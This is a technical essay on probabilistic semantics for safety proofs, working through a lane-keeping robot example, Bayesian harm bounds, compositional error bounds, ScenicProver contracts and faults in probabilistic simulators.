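Nondeterminism also appears when a modeller simplifies. For example, a modeller might divide the lane into cells 0.1 metres wide and record only which cell the robot is in. The probability that the robot is beyond 0.5 metres at the next step is 0.012 if it is now at 0.4 metres and 0.106 if it is just under 0.5. Both positions are in the same cell, so a faithful simplified model has to allow the whole range of probabilities.

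A footnote in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper defines when such a simplification is sound. It takes the true dynamics f : X → ΔX, a set A of abstract states, a relation a : X → 𝒫A that lists the abstract states describing each true state, and abstract dynamics g : A → ΔA, and requires f∘a ⪯ a∘g. The composites are only well typed if we read them from left to right, and even then the two sides have different types. Running f and then a gives a distribution over sets, in Δ(𝒫A), while running a and then g gives a set of distributions, in 𝒫(ΔA). The footnote doesn't define ⪯ between them.

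Two changes give both sides one type:

1. Turn the distribution over sets into a set of distributions by picking a member of each set, in every possible way, and averaging. *Convex Language Semantics for Nondeterministic Probabilistic Automata* (2018) uses this operation on convex sets: Σ pᵢUᵢ is the set of all Σ pᵢuᵢ with each uᵢ in Uᵢ.
2. Let g return a set of distributions, as the world model in the paper's own appendix does, and collect the sets g(α) for all abstract states α in a(x) into one convex set.

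Then ⪯ can mean "is contained in". For every true state x, each abstract description of its next step must be among those the abstract model allows. By induction on the number of steps, the worst-case probability of harm in the abstract model is at least the true one, provided that every abstract state describing a harmful state counts as harmful. Without the second change, hardly any simplification would qualify. If each position belongs to one cell, g would have to give the exact next-cell probabilities for every position in the cell, but in the example these differ by a factor of nearly nine.

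### A push of up to five centimetres

Now suppose that something, perhaps a draught or a careless worker, can push the robot by up to 0.05 metres at each step:

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |u(t)| ≤ 0.05.

The pusher sees the robot's position and everything before it, but chooses u(t) before the noise w(t). The same certificate, B(x) = exp(15.625 x²), still works. From position x the worst push is outwards, and the one-step average is at most

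1.118 exp(19.53 (0.8|x| + 0.05)²).

This exceeds B(x) by 0.174 at the centre, compared with 0.118 before. The largest excess now occurs about 0.53 metres out, where B is about 80 and the average next value is about 90. It is 9.43, so the bound is

P(harm) ≤ (1 + 100 × 9.43) / 6,107,000, or about 1.55 in 10,000,

for every strategy of the pusher. Without the push it was 2.1 in a million, about 74 times smaller.

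Much of the increase comes from the method. A robot with a constant push of +0.05 is never to the left of a robot with the same noise and any other allowed pushes, because the update is linear and no push exceeds 0.05. The constantly pushed robot's mean position stays below 0.25 metres and its standard deviation below 0.133, so it is beyond the right edge at any given step with probability at most 9.3 in a billion. Summing over both edges and 100 steps gives a worst case of at most 1.9 in a million, which the certificate overstates by a factor of at least 80. Changing the exponent doesn't help much. An exponent of 25, which greatly improved the bound for the undisturbed robot, now gives a bound above 1, and 15 and 16 both do slightly worse than 15.625.

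The order of choices matters less here than at the fork. If the pusher may see w(t) first, the excess at the centre rises to about 0.30. Half a metre out, though, the harmful direction is almost always clear without seeing w(t), so the maximum and the bound stay the same. If the pusher must fix all 100 pushes in advance, the direct calculation gives at most 0.93 in a million instead of 1.9.

### The worst case over all policies

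In a proof, "for every strategy of the pusher" should range only over measurable strategies. Suppose a strategy steers left when the robot's position lies in a Vitali set, which cannot be assigned a length, and right otherwise. The probability that it steers left at the second step is undefined, and so is P(harm). Dalrymple and colleagues' definition doesn't exclude such strategies.

For those, the certificate is enough. Its one-step inequality holds for each position and each push separately, so it holds under any policy for choosing the push, including policies with memory. The proof therefore doesn't require finding the worst policy or showing that one exists.

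Computing the worst case exactly is harder. Let V_n(x) be the highest probability of harm within n steps from x. The usual recursion is

V_{n+1}(x) = sup over u of ∫ V_n(y) k(x, u, dy)

for a safe position x, and it needs V_n to be measurable at every stage. The states where the supremum exceeds a given number form a projection, which may fail to be Borel even if k is. Dimitri Bertsekas and Steven Shreve worked out the remedy in their 1978 book *Stochastic Optimal Control*. If states and actions form Borel spaces and k is a Borel kernel, these sets are analytic at every stage, so V_n is universally measurable and the integral exists. For any tolerance, there is also a universally measurable policy that comes within that tolerance of the worst case from every state at once.

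The last claim can fail if all policies must be Borel. Some Borel sets in the unit square meet every vertical line but contain the graph of no Borel function. Suppose the adversary causes harm exactly when it chooses a point of such a set above the current state. Then the worst-case probability of harm is 1 from every state, but no single Borel policy achieves it from all of them. This doesn't affect an upper bound from a fixed start, because any universally measurable policy can be made Borel by changing it only on states that the run reaches with probability zero. But a semantics with only Borel policies can lack a single worst-case policy that later steps of a proof may need.

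These difficulties don't arise in the robot example. The pushes form a closed, bounded interval, and normal noise makes the integral continuous in x and u, so a worst push exists at every position.

### A distribution over theories

A Bayesian would object that guarding equally against every allowed model ignores evidence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from a countable list of theories, each a probability distribution over the whole sequence of observations. A prior gives each theory a weight, and data update the weights. The central assumption is that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero.

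One approach bounds the probability of harm that the true theory predicts. For independent, identically distributed data, it uses the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, that theory's prediction is at least as high as the true theory's, but the theorem gives no way to tell when there is enough. An average over all the theories could be too low, because the true theory may have little posterior weight.

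The second result doesn't need independent data. It uses the fact that 1 divided by the true theory's posterior weight is a supermartingale. By the inequality that finished the robot's proof, with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. So rank the theories by posterior weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times,

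P(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | theory) among those kept.

The data select which theories to keep, and those theories act as a credal set. The drawback is that this introduces δ, which has no counterpart in the robot's proof. An overall risk of one in a million requires δ to be smaller than that, and α to be smaller still.

For the robot, suppose the list has three theories:

| Theory | Prior weight | P(harm) in 100 steps |
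|---|---|---|
| Normal noise, standard deviation 0.08 m | 0.90 | below 1 in 100 billion |
| Normal noise, standard deviation 0.12 m | 0.05 | about 5 in 100,000 |
| As the first, plus a forklift knock once in a million steps | 0.05 | about 10 in 100,000 |

With δ at one in a million, α must be below 5 in 100 million. If the first theory is true, about 110 steps of data typically remove the second, since each step favours the first by a factor of about 1.14. The forklift theory stays until the robot has run for about 14 million steps without a knock, and until then the bound is about 10 in 100,000. This seems right, since the method drops a theory only when the evidence counts against it. However, the method cannot account for a forklift if no theory on the list includes one.

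Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent that picks among ten actions, where a reward above a threshold counts as harm and ends the episode. A hidden vector of ten bits determined the average rewards, so there were 1,024 candidates with equal prior weight. A guardrail blocked any action whose bound was too high. With α near 1 it rarely blocked anything and harm often occurred, while with α near 0 it rejected almost everything. The theorem guarantees only that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is positive only when α is below about 0.001, so only very cautious settings had a strong guarantee. In practice the bound held much more often than the theorem requires, though for large α the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of an action whose true probability of harm was 0.5.

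If the noise level can be any positive number, a smooth prior gives each exact value weight zero, so the assumption about the true theory fails unless the modeller uses a grid of values instead. The posterior also has to be computed, and Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem. Each theory has to give probabilities for everything it predicts, including how a worker reacts to the robot. Where the modeller has no such probabilities, the choice has to stay nondeterministic.

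## Combining models and the proofs of their parts

A model of a working warehouse includes a robot, sensors, brakes, other vehicles and people, and engineers keep revising every part. Redoing a proof about the whole model after every change would be impractical, so people who write safety proofs want to prove properties of each part once and then combine the results. This requires a compositional semantics, in which the meaning of a whole depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Two parts with the same meaning can then replace each other in any larger program without changing its meaning.

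### Replacing a part with an equal one

Perrone (2022), in *Markov Categories and Entropy*, treats kernels as boxes that can be wired together. If f is a kernel from X to Y and g is a kernel from Y to Z, then running f and feeding its result to g gives the kernel

(g ∘ f)(S | x) = ∫ g(S | y) f(dy | x).

This is the robot's two-step formula for any two kernels. The right-hand side contains f and g but nothing about the code behind them.

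Suppose an engineer splits the robot's disturbance into wheel slip, with standard deviation 0.064 metres, and floor unevenness, with standard deviation 0.048. The variances of independent draws add, and 0.064² + 0.048² = 0.08², so the sum has the same distribution as the old single draw. The bound of 2.1 in a million therefore still holds without a new proof. This works only if the rest of the program reads nothing but the sum. If another part of the model also reads the wheel slip, the new code outputs both the slip and the sum, and their joint distribution has no counterpart in the old program.

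Provers can also join proofs about successive stretches of time, but they have to choose which fact about the end of the first stretch the second proof will assume. Suppose the robot now has to run for 200 steps, and a prover wants to reuse the 100-step results. The prover can use a region. After 100 steps the robot is within half a metre of the centre, except with probability 180 in a million, and from anywhere in that region the next 100 steps have a bound of 10 in a million. The total is about 190 in a million, and the best choice of region only lowers it to about 50. Alternatively, the prover can use the fact that the certificate B has an expected value of at most 12.8 after the first 100 steps. The second stretch then has a bound of 4.0 in a million, and the total is 6.1 in a million. A fresh proof for all 200 steps gives a bound of 4.0 in a million.

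### Replacing a part with a similar one

A model's parts rarely match the real ones exactly, so a proof also needs to account for small differences. The usual measure is the total variation distance d(p, q), the largest difference between the probabilities that distributions p and q assign to the same event. For two kernels, it is the largest such distance over all starting states.

Errors measured this way add up. Let p and p′ be two distributions over the history so far, and f and f′ two kernels for the next step. Write fp for the joint distribution of the history and the next state. Perrone proves that

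d(fp, f′p′) ≤ d(p, p′) + d(f, f′).

The proof changes one thing at a time:

1. Change p to p′ and keep f. The probability of an event S is the average, over histories x, of the chance that the next state puts the run in S. This chance is a measurable function of x between 0 and 1. The average of such a function is itself an average, over levels u from 0 to 1, of the probability that the function exceeds u. Each of these probabilities changes by at most d(p, p′), so the average does too.
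2. Change f to f′ and keep p′. For each x, the chance changes by at most d(f, f′), so the average over x does too.
3. Add the two changes.

Because the inequality is about joint distributions, we can apply it one step at a time to cover whole trajectories. If each step of the model is within δ of reality, the model's probability for any event over 100 steps, including harm, is off by at most 100δ.

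This requirement is strict for the robot. An error of 10⁻⁴ per step can add up to 10⁻² over the run, almost 5,000 times the proven bound of 2.1 in a million. Keeping the total error from more than doubling the bound requires a per-step error δ of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

#### The (1 − δ)ⁿ bound

The bound 100δ can be sharpened slightly with a coupling, which is a way of running two random systems together so that their outcomes can be compared run by run. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) records the standard fact that two distributions have a coupling in which the outcomes differ with probability exactly equal to the total variation distance. So we can run the model and reality side by side, and as long as they have agreed so far, they agree at the next step with probability at least 1 − δ. (The coupling has to depend measurably on the state, which is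 possible for the real-valued states used here.) They agree for all n steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ, and therefore

P(harm in reality) ≤ P(harm in the model) + 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

The (1 − δ)ⁿ argument of Dalrymple and colleagues assumes that the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step. This can be made precise by requiring the model's next-step distribution to be within total variation distance δ of the real one. The formula then holds unchanged if the policy is safe on every run of the model. If the proof only bounds the probability of harm, that bound must be added to the failure probability, 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

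Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, get the same power of 1 − δ by tracking the overlap between two distributions. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of that overlap. The simulation lemma is a reinforcement learning result about how an inaccurate model distorts the estimated value of a policy. Lobel and Parr also show that their bound can't be improved without further information. In their example, one system stays in a good state forever, and the other falls into a bad state with probability δ at each step and never leaves. An unmodelled forklift that knocks the robot out of its lane has the same effect.

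#### Ways around the error budget

Such a small δ is hard to establish by testing. To show at 95% confidence that an unmodelled event has a probability below 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ per step, engineers would need about 143 million steps without one. That is 1.4 million runs, as many as they would need to establish the bound of 2.1 in a million by testing alone. Evidence for a small error therefore has to come largely from physics or from the way engineers built the system.

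Model errors matter only in states the system visits. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026), which compares ideal kernels with their compiled approximations, shows that the sum can use the average error over the states that one of the two systems visits. Suppose the robot's model is completely wrong more than 0.8 metres from the centre. The modelled robot is that far out at any given step with probability at most 2 in a billion, so this adds at most 2 in 10 million to the sum over 100 steps.

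The same paper shows that if each kernel contracts, meaning that it brings any two starting distributions closer together by a fixed factor ρ < 1, the total error is at most δ/(1 − ρ) for any number of steps. This bound doesn't help with harm, because the robot's harm flag never resets. A run with the flag set and a run without it therefore stay different, and ρ is practically 1.

A better remedy is to measure distance in metres. A constant sideways drift of 0.02 millimetres per step has a total variation distance of 10⁻⁴ from the model, and 4 nanometres is enough for 2 × 10⁻⁸. But if we couple the drifting robot with the modelled one by giving both the same disturbances, steering shrinks any gap between them by a fifth at each step, so the gap never exceeds 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 millimetres. The drifting robot can then leave the lane only if the modelled robot comes within 0.1 millimetres of the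 edge, and the certificate still gives 2.1 in a million. ARIA's April 2024 call for proposals suggests a distance of this kind, based on how far outcomes have to move, for stating that one model approximates another. Total variation is still the right measure for an unmodelled forklift, which doesn't move the robot by a small amount.

### Parts that run side by side

Two kernels can also run in parallel on separate inputs. Perrone's parallel product multiplies their probabilities, so using it means assuming that the two parts are independent. Total variation errors add here too, but the independence assumption is often the larger source of error.

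Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and independently, then both fail at a rate of at most 1/n². They mention the different sensors of a self-driving car as an example. Take two sensors that each fail with probability 10⁻³ per run. If they are independent, both fail with probability 10⁻⁶. Now suppose that fog, which occurs with probability 10⁻⁴, disables both, and that otherwise each fails independently with probability 9 × 10⁻⁴. Each sensor still fails with probability 10⁻³, but both fail with probability

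10⁻⁴ + 0.9999 × (9 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴,

which is about 100 times higher. No amount of testing one sensor at a time would reveal the difference. If all we know is that each sensor fails with probability 10⁻³, the probability that both fail could be anything from 0 to 10⁻³.

#### Logics for independence

Some program logics let a prover state such facts and check them line by line. *Lilac* (Li, Ahmed and Holtzen, 2023) adapts separation logic, which programmers use to prove that two pieces of code touch different parts of memory. The formula P ∗ Q, which ordinarily means that P and Q describe separate pieces of memory, in Lilac means that they describe independent sources of randomness.

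The frame rule makes proofs reusable. If a program turns any situation satisfying P into one satisfying Q, then it also turns F ∗ P into F ∗ Q, for any fact F. A proof about one module therefore remains valid when the module is combined with anything independent of it. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a program multiplies an input X by a fresh uniform draw between 0 and 1, and the proof shows that the result has half the expected value of X. The proof requires only that the new draw be independent of X, whatever the distribution of X.

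Another example has the same structure as the two sensors. The program tosses three fair coins X, Y and Z and sets A = (X or Z) and B = (Y or Z). Think of Z as the fog, and X and Y as each sensor's own fault. A and B are not independent, since both are true with probability 10/16, while the product of their probabilities is 9/16. But they are independent given Z. If Z is true, both are constants, and if Z is false, they equal X and Y. Lilac has an operator C for this kind of case analysis, and the conclusion takes the form

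C_{z←Z} (own A ∗ own B),

where "own A" introduces A without fixing its distribution. A prover can then multiply failure probabilities within each case, as in the calculation with the fog, but not across cases. Lilac also handles continuous variables. *Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence* (2026) uses it to check that attackers who read a few of a computation's intermediate values learn nothing about its secrets.

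*Bluebell* (Bao, D'Osualdo and Farzan, 2024) distinguishes two statements that are easy to confuse in English. "x ∼ μ ∗ y ∼ μ" means that x and y are independent draws from μ, while "x ∼ μ ∧ y ∼ μ" means only that each has distribution μ, so they may be correlated. Separate data sheets for two sensors support only the second statement.

Bluebell also supports couplings between two programs, so one can prove that one part can replace another without working out the distribution of either. In one example, a program encrypts a one-bit message by combining it with a random key bit, and the proof shows that the result has the same distribution as a fair coin flip. If the message is 0, the proof pairs each key with the same coin result, and if it is 1, with the opposite one. The argument about the drifting robot paired two systems in a similar way, but Bluebell covers only discrete distributions,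 so it cannot express that argument.

### Observations in one part change the others

Parts are harder to separate once a model learns from data. Suppose one module tosses a fair coin x, where heads means a pallet blocks the lane, and another takes a camera reading whose likelihood is 0.9 if x is heads and 0.1 if tails. The weights of the two cases are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing the first by their total raises the probability of a blocked lane from 0.5 to 0.9.

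Now suppose we normalise the camera module on its own, so that it returns proper probabilities. Its total weight is 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails, and dividing each total by itself gives 1. The module now gives both cases the same weight, so x stays at 0.5 and the camera's evidence has no effect, even though both modules define valid probability distributions.

Each module should therefore denote an unnormalised kernel, and the program should normalise once, at the end. In *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs with User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops*, Böck and Cito (2026) define a program's meaning in this way, as a density built up by multiplication as the program runs. They prove that this density always splits into one factor per sample statement in the code, even if loops execute a statement many times. Their analysis also finds which other random values each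 factor depends on, without running the program. They use these dependencies to speed up inference, but the same information could show a prover which factors an edit has changed, although the normalising constant still depends on every factor.

An observation can also destroy independence. Suppose the model with the two independent sensors conditions on an alarm that sounds when at least one has failed. Given the alarm, each sensor has failed with probability of about 0.5, but both have failed with probability 0.0005, not the 0.25 that independence would give. This problem does not arise for the frame rule of Li and colleagues, because the programs they verify draw values but never score runs. In a language with scoring, the rule would need an extra condition.

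It is right to normalise a module alone in two cases. The first is when its total weight is the same for every input, because the division then changes nothing that matters. The second is when the module describes someone else's reasoning, such as a driver judging from a glance whether the road is clear, because the driver's evidence should change the driver's beliefs and not the modeller's.

### Contracts

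When a component is too complicated to model with an exact kernel, engineers often use a contract, which states that the component meets a guarantee if certain assumptions hold. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that attaches probabilities to contracts and combines them into a safety argument for a whole system, using Scenic programs to describe the environment.

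A ScenicProver contract is a pair of formulas in temporal logic, an assumption A and a guarantee G. A run satisfies the contract if A is false or G is true. Evidence for a contract consists of a number p and a confidence c, and it is sound if, with probability at least c, the contract really does hold with probability at least p. There are three sources of evidence:

- Tests. The tool simulates n independent runs, counts those that satisfy the contract, and computes an exact lower confidence limit.
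- Proofs. A Lean proof that every possible run satisfies the contract gives p = 1. This works for components that consist of loop-free arithmetic.
- Assumptions. The user states p and c, for example from a manufacturer's data sheet.

The tool then combines the evidence. If one contract implies another, its p also applies to the other. If a system needs two contracts with probabilities p₁ and p₂ to hold, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, at confidence c₁c₂. The probability bound is the union bound on their failures, so it holds even if those failures share a cause. But the rule does not account for the benefit of redundancy. If two sensors each fail with probability 10⁻³, it cannot establish that both fail together with probability 10⁻⁶.

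The confidence c₁c₂ assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. Vin and colleagues note that one simulated run can provide evidence for every contract at once, which would break this assumption. The confidence c₁ + c₂ − 1 can be used instead, because it is valid however the evidence was gathered. For two confidences of 99.9%, it gives 99.8%, which is only 0.0001 percentage points lower than the product.

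Vin and colleagues introduce a rule, the weak merge, that combines contracts covering different conditions. If the first contract covers the runs where A₁ holds, the second covers the rest, and their guarantees hold on those runs with probability at least p₁ and p₂ respectively, then the probability that the appropriate guarantee holds is at least p₁P(A₁) + p₂(1 − P(A₁)). In practice, the tool draws a starting scene and, if a proof already covers it, counts the run as a success without simulating it.

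#### The braking case study

The first case study is a car that brakes automatically and must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's maker guarantees the same in clear weather. The camera has no guarantee. If two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the truth, the median is too, so a Lean proof covers the roughly 35% of scenes where both guarantees apply. The tests only have to cover the other 65%. Another Lean proof shows that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short, and Vin and colleagues assume that full braking slows the car as specified with probability 99%.

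After eight hours of simulation, the perception system had a lower bound of 95.59%. Combining this with the 99% bound for the brakes gives 94.59% for the whole car, at 99.8% confidence. When the tests covered all conditions instead, the same amount of simulation gave 91.55%.

Judging by the printed logs, most of this gain probably did not come from saved simulation time. In the tests of all conditions, the perception system failed in 220 of 3,594 completed runs, or 6.1%. In the other analysis, it failed in 197 of 5,519, or 3.6%, but that total includes 1,876 runs that the tool counted as successes without simulation. Both figures estimate the same probability, yet they differ by more than five standard errors. The simplest explanation is that the simulated sensors broke their guarantees in about 7% of the runs that the proof covered, though the two sets of tests may have differed in some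 other way. If the failure rate had been 3.6% in both, testing all conditions would have given a bound of about 94.4%, almost as good as 94.59%. The contract relied on a data sheet for these guarantees, and a few thousand simulated runs were enough to cast doubt on it.

#### The drone case study

The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. It must stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and it must move closer whenever it is too far away. It estimates its position by satellite and camera, and each method has an assumed error of at most 0.3 metres under its rated conditions. Proofs and assumptions cover the 53% of scenes where all rated conditions hold.

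No simulated run failed. The compositional analysis simulated 1,738 runs and counted another 1,980 as successes, which gave a lower bound of 99.81% on the success probability at 99.9% confidence. Testing without the split gave a bound of 99.61% from 1,752 runs. The gain here is what the theory predicts, because counting about twice as many runs halves the bound on the failure probability.

Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the car by hand, which took a long time. For the drone, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote proofs of similar complexity in a few minutes. Using AI to write the proofs does not weaken the argument, because ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts and Lean checks the proofs.

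Both bounds are far from the robot's 2.1 in a million. A bound of one in a million at 99.9% confidence requires about 6.9 million runs without a failure. To reach that bound with 1,738 simulations, the proofs would have to cover 99.975% of all scenes.

#### Whether the theory covers continuous draws

Vin and colleagues define the probability of a run as the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the probability of a contract as a sum over runs. This is correct for discrete models. But the car's simulated camera adds normally distributed noise, so every individual run has probability zero. Taken literally, the definition then gives every contract probability zero.

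The theorems still hold if we replace the sum with a distribution over runs built from kernels, because the proofs in the paper's appendix use only a few facts that are true of any probability distribution. The rule for tests needs independent runs with yes-or-no outcomes, and the rule for implied contracts needs an event to be at least as probable as any event it contains. The rule for two contracts is the union bound. The weak merge splits the runs into two disjoint events and conditions on each, which is valid if both have positive probability.

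The restated theory needs three conditions:

1. Each step must be a kernel. The paper treats components as deterministic functions, although its simulated sensors are random, and kernels cover both.
2. The runs that satisfy a contract must form an event. For temporal formulas over steps this is automatic, as long as the basic conditions are Borel.
3. Runs must end with probability 1, since the theory has no place for endless runs. A time limit ensures this.

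#### What survives a change of component

After a change, engineers don't need to retest an unchanged component if its contract was proved for every run, but they may need to if the contract was only tested. The probability that a tested contract holds is an average over the runs of the whole system, so a change to one component can alter it for another. If engineers fit weaker brakes, the car will spend its time at different distances and speeds, and the unchanged perception system may fail more or less often. Vin and colleagues argue that engineers need to retest only the components that changed, but their own theory doesn't support this for tested contracts.

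A probabilistic guarantee is reusable only if it holds for every input, not just on average over the inputs the old system produced. The robot's one-step inequality is reusable because it holds at every position. For a tested component, engineers could instead bound how much the change shifts the distribution of runs and add that bound to the failure probability.

### The three kinds of composition in ARIA's call

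In its call for proposals, ARIA asks for modelling languages that can combine models in three ways. It also asks that a small change to a component require only a small change to the proof. The table compares the three ways with what kernels and ScenicProver offer.

| Composition | With kernels | In ScenicProver |
|---|---|---|
| One system's output sets another's parameters | Kernel composition | Components pass values to each other |
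| Alternative modes, with transitions between them | The mode becomes part of the state | Weak merge, mostly for conditions fixed at the start |
| Parallel systems that must agree on a shared boundary | Simple only if one side determines the boundary | Components share one simulated environment |

One certificate can sometimes cover all of a robot's modes. Suppose the robot has a gentle mode that corrects only 15% of its distance from the centre at each step, instead of 20%. In this mode the certificate's expected value rises by at most 0.1185 per step, compared with 0.1180 with the 20% correction. The bound is therefore still 2.1 in a million, even if somebody switches between the modes at the worst possible moments. In a mode that corrects only 10%, the certificate's expected value would rise by about a third per step near the edge of the lane, and the prover would need a different certificate.

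Agreement on a boundary is the hardest of the three. Suppose two teams have each modelled the robot's disturbance as a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.08 metres, and the combined model requires them to agree. If agreement means conditioning on the two values being equal, the result is a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.057 metres. The modelled disturbances are now smaller, so P(harm) falls, although the robot has not changed. That would be right if the two models were independent evidence, but not if both teams had used the same data.

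Models are easier to combine if each one allows a set of possible distributions. Agreement between two models can then mean that the true distribution lies in both sets, so the combined model is the intersection of the sets and requires no normalising. Any bound that holds for every distribution in one set also holds for every distribution in the intersection, so a proof of a bound for either model carries over unchanged. If the intersection is empty, every bound holds trivially, so the prover must also show that the sets overlap.

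## Matching the program's meaning to the simulator that runs

The proofs so far are about what a program means and do not involve running it, so a fault in a simulator cannot make the robot's certificate false. Such a fault matters when a number in the safety argument comes from running code. For example, ScenicProver's tested contracts rely on simulated runs, engineers check models by comparing simulated runs with real ones, and a deployed system may simulate an action before deciding whether it is safe.

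Several links connect the mathematics to such a run, and each can break in its own way:

| Link | What can break | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| Denotational to operational semantics | The interpreter makes a random draw twice where the mathematics makes it once | Plausible results with the wrong spread |
| Compiler and inference code | A density loses a factor, or data count twice | Plausible but wrong posteriors, sometimes a crash |
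| Sampler | Tails end too early, or there are too few random bits | Rare events never happen |
| Arithmetic | Rounding, cancellation, overflow | Impossible values, or a proved bound that fails |
| Physics engine | The time step varies, or parallel threads finish in a different order | The same seed gives different runs |

### Adequacy in practice

An adequacy theorem covers the first link. For a language without scoring, it states that, for any program t and event U, the probability that a run of t ends in U equals the probability that the denotational semantics gives U. With scoring, each run also returns a weight, and the theorem states that the measure of U equals the expected weight of a run, counting runs that end outside U as 0.

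Suppose w is one draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.08, and the program returns w + w. The result should have standard deviation 0.16. An interpreter that replaces the name w with its definition makes two draws, and the standard deviation falls to 0.113. This replacement is harmless in a language without randomness, so the mistake is easy to make.

In *Iris in Lean*, De Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues (2026) show how provers use adequacy. They prove in a program logic that a program which sorts a list and then checks the result always passes its own check. An adequacy theorem turns this into a claim stated only in terms of the language's step-by-step rules: the program never gets stuck, and it returns "true" if it stops. A reader can understand the final claim without understanding the logic.

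The step-by-step rules still describe an idealised machine. The machine in the 2016 theorem of Staton, Yang and colleagues draws exact real numbers and never rounds them, unlike any ordinary simulator.

### Faults in compilers and inference code

Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems*, made the first systematic study of bugs in such systems. They searched the code histories of Stan, Edward and Pyro for words such as "overflow" and "accuracy", narrowed 1,837 changes to 455 that fixed code, and classed 118 of those as specific to probabilistic inference.

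| Kind of bug | Number | Usual symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm or accuracy | 35 | Inaccurate but plausible results |
| Dimensions or boundary values | 38 | Exceptions, or special values such as "not a number" |
| Language or translation | 26 | Failed builds, runtime errors or wrong results |
| General numerical | 19 | Inaccurate results or special values |

The accuracy bugs are the most worrying for a safety argument, because the program returns a wrong answer without crashing. They included missing terms in formulas and double-counted values. Dutta and colleagues then built ProbFuzz, which generates small models with data, runs them in Stan, Edward and Pyro, and compares the answers. In one generated model, every y was seven times its x, so the slope should have been 7. Edward, Pyro and an older system called BUGS gave about 7, but Stan gave about 1. ProbFuzz found 67 previously unknown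 bugs, and developers accepted 51 fixes.

Those versions are long out of date, but newer faults look similar. The Wald distribution produces only positive numbers. According to the Hypothesis project, which makes a testing tool for Python, a language model wrote a test of this property for NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, and the test failed because NumPy returned negative numbers. The cause was catastrophic cancellation, the loss of accuracy when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Version 2.3.4 of NumPy fixed it. Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing* gives a failing input with mean 265,150 and scale 0.0039. Half the draws from that distribution should be below 0.009, so an error that is small relative to the mean can make a draw negative.

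Errors in the models themselves can go unnoticed just as easily. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (Jarma, Dall and colleagues, 2026) turns the advice in a popular statistics textbook into 17 automatic tests and tries them on 59 PyMC models. One test simulates data from known parameters and checks that the model recovers them. Another checks that the posterior is narrower than the prior. The paper's introductory example, a short textbook model, turned out to have a small bug in its prior.

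Jarma and colleagues also tried mutation testing, in which a tool makes small edits to the code to check whether the tests catch them. The standard edits did not produce the kinds of fault that the 17 tests are meant to detect. A good mutation score may therefore be weak evidence that the posterior is right.

### Why total variation fails for rounded numbers

The per-step total variation errors from the proofs about combined models are useless for measuring the error that 64-bit arithmetic introduces. A 64-bit number has at most 2^64 possible values, so the simulator's positions always belong to a finite set, and the continuous model gives every finite set of positions probability zero. The total variation distance between the model and the simulator is therefore 1 after a single step, even if their positions agree to 15 digits.

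This distance can be dangerous in some uses, such as differential privacy, which protects people by adding random noise to published statistics so that removing one person's data hardly changes the output distribution. If a program computes the noise in floating point, some outputs can arise from one data set but not from its neighbour, and a single such output reveals which data set was used. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) reports that floating-point samplers have led to critical breaches of privacy.

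A harm event such as "|x| is at least 1" hardly depends on the last digits of x, so a proof can run the robot's model and its simulator with the same disturbances and bound the gap between them in metres. Suppose rounding changes each step by at most 10⁻⁷ metres, roughly the error of 32-bit arithmetic at this scale. As with the robot that drifted sideways, the gap then never exceeds 10⁻⁷/0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ metres. If the simulated robot reaches 1 metre, the modelled one reaches at least 0.9999995, so it is enough to prove the bound for the slightly larger harm event "|x| is at least 0.9999995". The certificate's threshold falls from exp(15.625) by a factor of 1.000016, and the bound is still 2.1 in a million.

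In general, for any margin η,

P(simulated harm) ≤ P(the model comes within η of harm) + P(the gap exceeds η).

The method works well here because steering shrinks earlier errors. If each step multiplied the distance from the centre by 1.2 instead of 0.8, rounding errors of 10⁻⁷ could grow to 41 metres in 100 steps. In 64-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are about 10⁻¹⁶, they would grow to only 4 × 10⁻⁸ metres.

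Comparisons need separate treatment. In the Scenic fragment, the car brakes when a pedestrian is closer than a threshold drawn uniformly between 4 and 7 metres. If the simulator's distance is wrong by up to 5 × 10⁻⁷ metres, the simulated car can brake when the modelled one does not, or the reverse, if the threshold falls between their two distances. This has probability at most 1.7 in 10 million per comparison. Over 100 steps of approach, the total is at most 17 in a million, about eight times the robot's whole bound. With 64-bit numbers, the probability is negligible.

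### Cut-off tails

The gap also depends on how the simulator draws its normal disturbances. A common method, Box–Muller, takes two uniform draws u and v between 0 and 1 and returns

z = √(−2 ln u) cos(2πv).

A large z requires a tiny u. If u is a multiple of 2⁻³², its smallest positive value limits draws to √(64 ln 2), or about 6.7, standard deviations from the mean. With multiples of 2⁻⁵³, the limit is about 8.6.

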